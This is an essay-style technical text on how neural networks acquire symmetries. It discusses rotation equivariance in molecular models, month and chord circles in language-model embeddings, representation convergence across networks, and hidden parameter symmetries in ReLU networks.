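We can measure how much of a network's error comes from asymmetry. We run the network on a molecule in every orientation, rotate each prediction back, and average the results. This average is exactly equivariant. The network's mean squared error equals the squared error of the average plus the variance of the individual predictions around it. For example, if the true energy is 0.5 and a network predicts 0.6 in one orientation and 0.8 in another, its mean squared error is 0.05. The average prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.04, so asymmetry accounts for the other 0.01, or 20%.

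Shen, Nowara and colleagues tracked this share in three unconstrained networks in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025). The share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, though it sometimes rose again.

- In EScAIP, which predicts forces, it fell to about 0.1%.
- In Proteína, a protein generator similar to AlphaFold 3, it depended on how much noise the input contained, and after a million steps it ranged from 0.04% to about 6%.
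- In VoxMol, which cleans up blurred images of molecules, it fell from 80% to about 2% and later rose to between 5% and 10%.

EScAIP started closer to rotation symmetry because its internal features don't change under rotation. Only its last step can break the symmetry, because it multiplies the x, y and z components of each arrow by numbers computed with separate weights. In the two-atom example, factors of −0.2 for x and −0.22 for y would give forces that don't rotate with the molecule. Training only had to make the three sets of weights converge. More generally, Shen and colleagues found that the part of the loss due to asymmetry has more even curvature than the rest, so gradient descent can reduce it more easily.

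In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found that the typical asymmetry in PET, an unconstrained transformer for atoms, was 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for forces. These percentages compare the sizes of the errors, so they are higher than percentages of squared error would be. An asymmetry 31% as large as the total error makes up only about 10% of the squared error.

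Shen's team argues that the small increase in loss from asymmetry may be acceptable, since equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower. The argument assumes that an equivariant network would have learned roughly what the unconstrained one predicts on average. Brehmer's result casts doubt on that assumption. If asymmetry typically accounts for a few percent of the loss, removing it can't halve the loss, so most of the equivariant transformer's advantage must have another source. The transformer may need less capacity because it never has to learn the same collision in many orientations. Brehmer's team also points out that it has operations that describe free motion and gravity compactly. These operations would help even if the symmetry did not.

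In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) scored 64 trained potentials on physical requirements, where 1 is perfect. On rotation, most networks with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98, while the unconstrained families PET, AllScAIP and ORB scored close to zero. The scale is deliberately severe. A deviation of 0.001 scores 0.37 and a deviation of 0.01 scores 0.00005, so a score near zero can come from an error too small to matter in many uses.

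*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leftover asymmetry causes errors by removing it. The study used PET to predict the infrared and Raman spectra of 7,184 molecules. The worst predictions varied more with the molecule's orientation, but averaging over 24 orientations clearly improved only one of them, the spectrum of 4-bromobenzaldehyde, whose match with the reference rose from 0.89 to 0.96. The failures were mostly in kinds of molecule that were rare in the training data, so asymmetry looks like a symptom of poor coverage rather than the cause of the errors. Larger versions of PET were both more accurate and more symmetric.

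### Limits of the built-in versions

An equivariant network can have the right symmetry and still be unable to represent the answer. Suppose an atom has six neighbors, one in each direction along three perpendicular axes. The arrows to opposite neighbors cancel, so a network that describes the surroundings by adding up arrows gets no information about direction. An arrow is a pattern of order 1. The finer patterns of orders 2 and 3 also cancel, and the first that doesn't is of order 4. Engineers often leave out such high orders because the computation required rises steeply with the order.

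Abbott and colleagues showed the effect in gold, whose atoms have surroundings with the same symmetry. They trained MACE, an equivariant network, to predict electronic properties with patterns up to order 6. When MACE's features stopped at a lower order, its predictions for the patterns above that order were often no better on new structures than predicting zero. MACE succeeded when its features included all the orders, but it ran more slowly than a PET model of the same size.

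Designers can also build in only part of the symmetry. Some networks respect rotations but not reflections, which reduces the computation they need. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested such networks on a crystal whose mirror planes mean, by Neumann's principle, that one component of internal stress must be zero. One version of eSEN scored 0.98 on rotation and 0.04 on this mirror-symmetry test. In a long simulation, the forbidden stress would slowly tilt the sides of the simulated crystal. Averaging the predictions for the crystal and its mirror image removes the problem but doubles the computation.

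### A network that cannot tell a 6 from a 9

Built-in symmetry does more harm when the task lacks that symmetry. In some typefaces, a 9 is a 6 turned upside down. A network that gives the same output for an image and its rotated copy must then give the same output for both digits. If all ten digits are equally common, it can identify at most half of the 6s and 9s correctly, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 90%.

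More training examples can't help, because no setting of the weights distinguishes the two digits. An unconstrained network could learn the difference easily, unless the engineer augmented its data with rotated digits that kept their old labels. Such augmentation fails in the same way as the architecture because it also relies on the assumption that rotating a digit doesn't change its label.

This problem also arises for molecules when something outside them picks out a direction. In an electric field of strength F, a rigid molecule whose charge is unevenly spread has an extra energy of −pF·cos θ, where p measures how uneven the charge is and θ is the angle between the molecule and the field. A rotation-invariant network that receives no information about the field must predict the same extra energy at every θ. Over random orientations, the extra energy averages zero and its square averages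 p²F²/3, so the network's mean squared error is at least p²F²/3. This minimum quadruples when the field doubles and is zero when there is no field.

### The architecture or the fact it matches

The same invariant network can be exactly right, slightly wrong or badly wrong, depending on the electric field. So by French and Saatsi's standard, its success depends on a fact about the molecule's situation that engineers did not decide by choosing the architecture.

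Networks without built-in rotation symmetry come close to it when trained on rotated examples, and they predict well, so accurate prediction doesn't require building the symmetry in. The architecture affects how exactly the symmetry holds and, judging by the scaling studies, how much data and computing a network needs to reach a given accuracy. Both methods carry over to orientations the network has never seen because the physics of a molecule doesn't depend on its orientation.

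Rotation symmetry, whether in nature or in the architecture, isn't enough to make the predictions correct. The formula ½(d − 7)² is as invariant as ½(d − 4)², but it gives the wrong energy at almost every distance. Symmetry rules out many wrong formulas, but training data are still needed to select among the rest. In *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, Ananth and Yue (2026) proved that, under explicit assumptions, a potential can respect rotations and reflections and make only tiny errors per atom, yet lead a simulation of a large system to settle into almost entirely the wrong arrangements. Their examples are worst cases, and they don't claim that any existing potential behaves this way.

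Giving the network the direction of the electric field as an input repairs the mismatch. Rotating the molecule and the field together leaves θ unchanged, so the energy is invariant again. Brehmer's team likewise included the direction of gravity as an input, because falling objects would otherwise have been an unsuitable test of rotation symmetry.

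## Symmetries in the data that nobody built into the network

Designers of molecular networks knew about rotation symmetry before training, but language models also show regularities that nobody planned. For example, a model's internal activity for the names of the twelve months forms a rough circle in calendar order, although nothing in its architecture refers to months or circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this circle to a symmetry of written text.

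### Why the months form a circle

The explanation starts with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. Simple embedding methods learn only from how often words occur near each other. If words i and j occur near each other with probability P_ij, and have separate frequencies P_i and P_j, their score is

M = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j).

The score is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 for two words that occur together three times as often as that. Training gives each word a vector, and the dot product of two words' vectors comes close to their score.

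Suppose the score of two months depends only on how far apart they are around the year. Then January and February have the same score as November and December, or as December and January. The circle follows from this assumption in four steps.

1. Replacing every month with the next one, and December with January, leaves all the scores unchanged, and therefore all the dot products.
2. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products have the same shape, so a single rotation (possibly with a reflection) carries every month's vector to the next month's.
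3. Twelve repetitions bring every vector back to its starting point. A rotation like this turns one or more flat planes, each by a multiple of 30 degrees. (It can also flip a direction or leave it alone.)
4. In each of these planes the months lie on a circle. In one plane they are 30 degrees apart, in calendar order. In another they are 60 degrees apart, so January and July share a position.

The size of each circle depends on how the score falls with distance, so the symmetry alone does not determine it. If the score falls in equal steps from 1 for a month with itself to −1 for months half a year apart, the calendar circle is about 2.7 times as wide as the next largest, so it dominates a two-dimensional picture.

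The derivation also makes an assumption about training. Methods such as word2vec learn two vectors for each word and fit the dot products between one word's first vector and another word's second. The mixing symmetry of a linear network applies to these two sets of vectors, and by itself would allow an ellipse instead of the circle. Karkada and colleagues exclude the ellipse by choosing starting weights for which the corresponding conserved quantities are zero, so gradient flow keeps the two sets of vectors equally stretched. The derivation therefore combines a symmetry of the text with a conservation law that comes from the architecture and the training rule.

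### Where the symmetry holds and where it fails

Karkada and colleagues found the circle in embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, and in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the premise on a smaller Wikipedia collection. The average score for pairs of months at each distance accounted for 87% of the variation in the individual scores. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in one plane and 66 degrees in another, compared with 30 and 60 under exact symmetry.

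The embeddings deviate from the symmetry where the text does. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb. Years form an open curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence that doesn't repeat, but the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which an unusual number of Wikipedia articles discuss. In Gemma, the distortion of "May" fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. Word embeddings can't use context this way, and the theory doesn't yet cover this effect.

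Karkada's team also tested whether the circle depends on months occurring together. They reset the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle, because many other words are seasonal and carry enough information to put the months in order. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten well-chosen seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

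By French and Saatsi's standard, this changes the explanation. The circle depends on a wider pattern in which the time of year affects the whole vocabulary, not on the symmetry of the month-to-month scores, which the researchers had removed.

The derivation concerns only the positions of the words, so the words can form a circle without the model representing anything between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the similar circle that the seven days of the week form in three language models. If the arc from Monday to Tuesday represented the passing hours, "late on Monday" should lie well along it. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as far. Pushing the model's activity along the arc hardly changed the hour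 it predicted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of symmetry. One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up by the same number of semitones, or exchanging major and minor by what music theorists call inversion, should leave the table of scores unchanged. Imposing both symmetries on the table kept 82% of its variation. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords kept nearly as much.

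The twelve major chords have the same twelvefold symmetry as the months, but their main circle is the circle of fifths, not the chords in semitone order. Each semitone is a turn of 150 degrees, so a fifth, which is seven semitones, is a turn of 1,050 degrees. That is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbors. The months and the chords have different main circles because their scores vary with distance in different ways, which the symmetry does not determine. Other researchers had already found the circle of fifths in embeddings of popular songs, so it was not a new prediction.

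The third example includes something closer to a risky prediction. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that when prompts ask about closeness in the sky, language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory also implies finer patterns. These belong to a family called spherical harmonics, the simplest of which are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere. The next simplest vary twice as quickly across the sky. Storan's team found the finer patterns, in the expected order, in five of the seven models.

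They then looked for the sphere in text. From 24 astronomy books, they chose four in which pairs of objects close together in the sky tended to have higher scores. The embeddings from these books matched the true sky positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had selected the books using a related test. In the general Wikipedia text, which was about 130 times as long, the scores had almost no relation to the sky. The symmetry is therefore a property of star guides rather than of English in general.

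### Whether different networks learn the same thing

If the data shape representations, networks with different architectures should learn similar representations from similar data. Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

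To test this, researchers take pairs of images and captions, give the images to one network and the captions to another, and compare the results. Some measures compare all the similarities among the images with all the similarities among the captions. Others check only whether an image and its caption have the same nearest neighbors. Suppose one network places four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Every item has the same nearest neighbor in both, but the gap in the middle is 9 in the first and 2 in the second.

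*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can look alike by chance. With a fixed number of examples, measures based on all the similarities between examples give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which raises chance scores for deeper networks because they have more pairs. Width affects neighbor overlap much less. With 1,024 examples and ten neighbors each, unrelated networks share only about 1% of neighbors, whatever their width.

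They correct the score by shuffling the captions repeatedly and measuring what the whole procedure scores when no real match exists. Let τ be the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. If the highest possible score is 1, an observed score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, with τ = 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA, a standard global measure, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the networks matched more closely in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart the neighbors are.

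Later work both extends and limits this conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds convergence beyond small neighborhoods, in the basic set of links that connects all the items, but this convergence weakens under measures that require closer agreement on distances. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbor overlap between vision and language networks falls as the set of test items grows. It also finds that the two kinds of network agree on broad categories but much less on the order within a category, and that recent language models no longer align better with vision as they get stronger.

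As with sharpness, whether networks appear to converge depends on which differences we ignore. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that researchers commonly classify similarity measures by the transformations that leave them unchanged. Neighbor overlap ignores any distortion that preserves the neighbors, so it can't show that two networks share a geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the representations are supposed to converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) sets out a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of their data. I think the evidence so far supports at most this reading, and only for coarse structure.

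### The argument from shared behavior

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* draws a more general conclusion from such similarities. If many different systems behave in the same way, the behavior should depend mainly on what they have in common, so it should be simpler to explain than any one of the systems. The paper suggests that the common factor may be the structure of data. No learning method can do well on completely arbitrary data, so the datasets on which deep learning succeeds must share something. Many kinds of images and sounds have similar statistics, and word frequencies follow nearly the same law in many languages. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

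The first step of this argument is sound, but networks share more than their data. Nearly all of them learn by gradient descent, and in the theorem on aligned representations in linear networks, the alignment comes from the noise in that process. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have to vary one factor at a time.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999. In every model studied, the embeddings of these numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same patterns appear in older word embeddings and even in how often each number occurs in text, which involves no network (presumably because people favor round numbers). This is very strong evidence that the data plays a role in producing the patterns.

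But a network can't necessarily use the repeating pattern. Fu's team trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested whether a simple classifier could predict a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and a newer recurrent network 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance even though its period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's, because other variation in its embeddings obscured the pattern.

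Fu and colleagues then replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn according to the original frequencies. The repeating patterns remained, but the transformer's score fell to chance. The choice of optimizer mattered too. The data alone therefore explain the feature that all the systems share, but the more useful structure also depends on the architecture and the optimizer.

### Symmetries that appear at particular weights

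Data can also give the loss a symmetry that the architecture lacks. If every training image is mirror-symmetric, two pixels in mirrored positions always have equal values, so raising a neuron's weight for one and lowering its weight for the other by the same amount doesn't change the network's output on these images. The two weights always have the same gradient, so gradient descent never changes the difference between them, even with finite steps. Anselmi, Manzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Data Symmetries and Learning in Fully Connected Neural Networks*, proved that weights which start out symmetric stay symmetric in this case, and also when the dataset contains the mirror image of every example. They confirmed the effect on handwritten digits. If the weights started out random, as they ordinarily do, their initial differences would remain unless something like weight decay removed them.

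Other symmetries depend on where training has taken the weights. Suppose all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a hidden neuron contributes v·relu(x − 5). The neuron is "dead" because it outputs zero for every training example, so v can take any value without affecting the loss. If the neuron were relu(x − 0.5), v would affect the loss. The symmetry also fails for some inputs outside the training data, since the neuron contributes 2v when the input is 7.

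A neuron that is always active creates a different symmetry. Let two neurons contribute v₁·relu(u₁x + b₁) and v₂·relu(u₂x + b₂), and suppose both sums are positive for every training example. ReLU then does nothing, and we can mix the two neurons as in a linear network. Besides the usual rescaling laws, gradient flow now conserves

v₁v₂ − u₁u₂ − b₁b₂,

but only until one of the neurons falls silent on some example. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that symmetries of this local kind give conserved quantities in general. It also identifies symmetries that arise only from stacking layers, and these do not.

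The amount of symmetry therefore varies from one weight setting to another. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, quantified this by counting the independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. The count differs across the weight space of a single architecture. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated how often networks with random starting weights have hidden symmetries, meaning those beyond reordering and rescaling, and found them more common in deeper networks and rarer in wider ones.

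An engineer can influence how likely these symmetries are but can't identify them from the design. She has to examine the trained weights, much as a crystallographer has to examine a crystal. However, each symmetry belongs to a single network at a single stage of training, so it applies even less widely than the rescaling symmetry.

### How close data symmetries come to natural ones

The symmetries of text resemble those of physics in ways that parameter symmetries do not. Researchers found them by measurement, and they could have turned out to be false, as the sky symmetry is for general Wikipedia text. They also affect many architectures, unlike rescaling symmetry.

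These symmetries hold less widely than laws of nature. The year repeats because the Earth orbits the Sun, but people divided it into twelve months, and the seven-day week is purely a convention. The symmetry of the chords holds in Bach's chorales, but another composer's music might lack it. In Lange's terms, these symmetries are byproducts of what many people chose to write, so there is no reason to expect them in text on other subjects or by people with other writing habits. Storan and colleagues warn that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

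The symmetries in a text are more like those of a crystal than those of a physical law. The text's statistics and the training rule together imply that the network will arrange the months in a circle, much as a crystal's structure and the laws of electromagnetism together rule out some properties the crystal could otherwise have. The network's designers didn't choose those statistics, so the circle is evidence about the text as well as the network. This is less true when engineers select or rewrite the training text, because they then choose some of its symmetries too.
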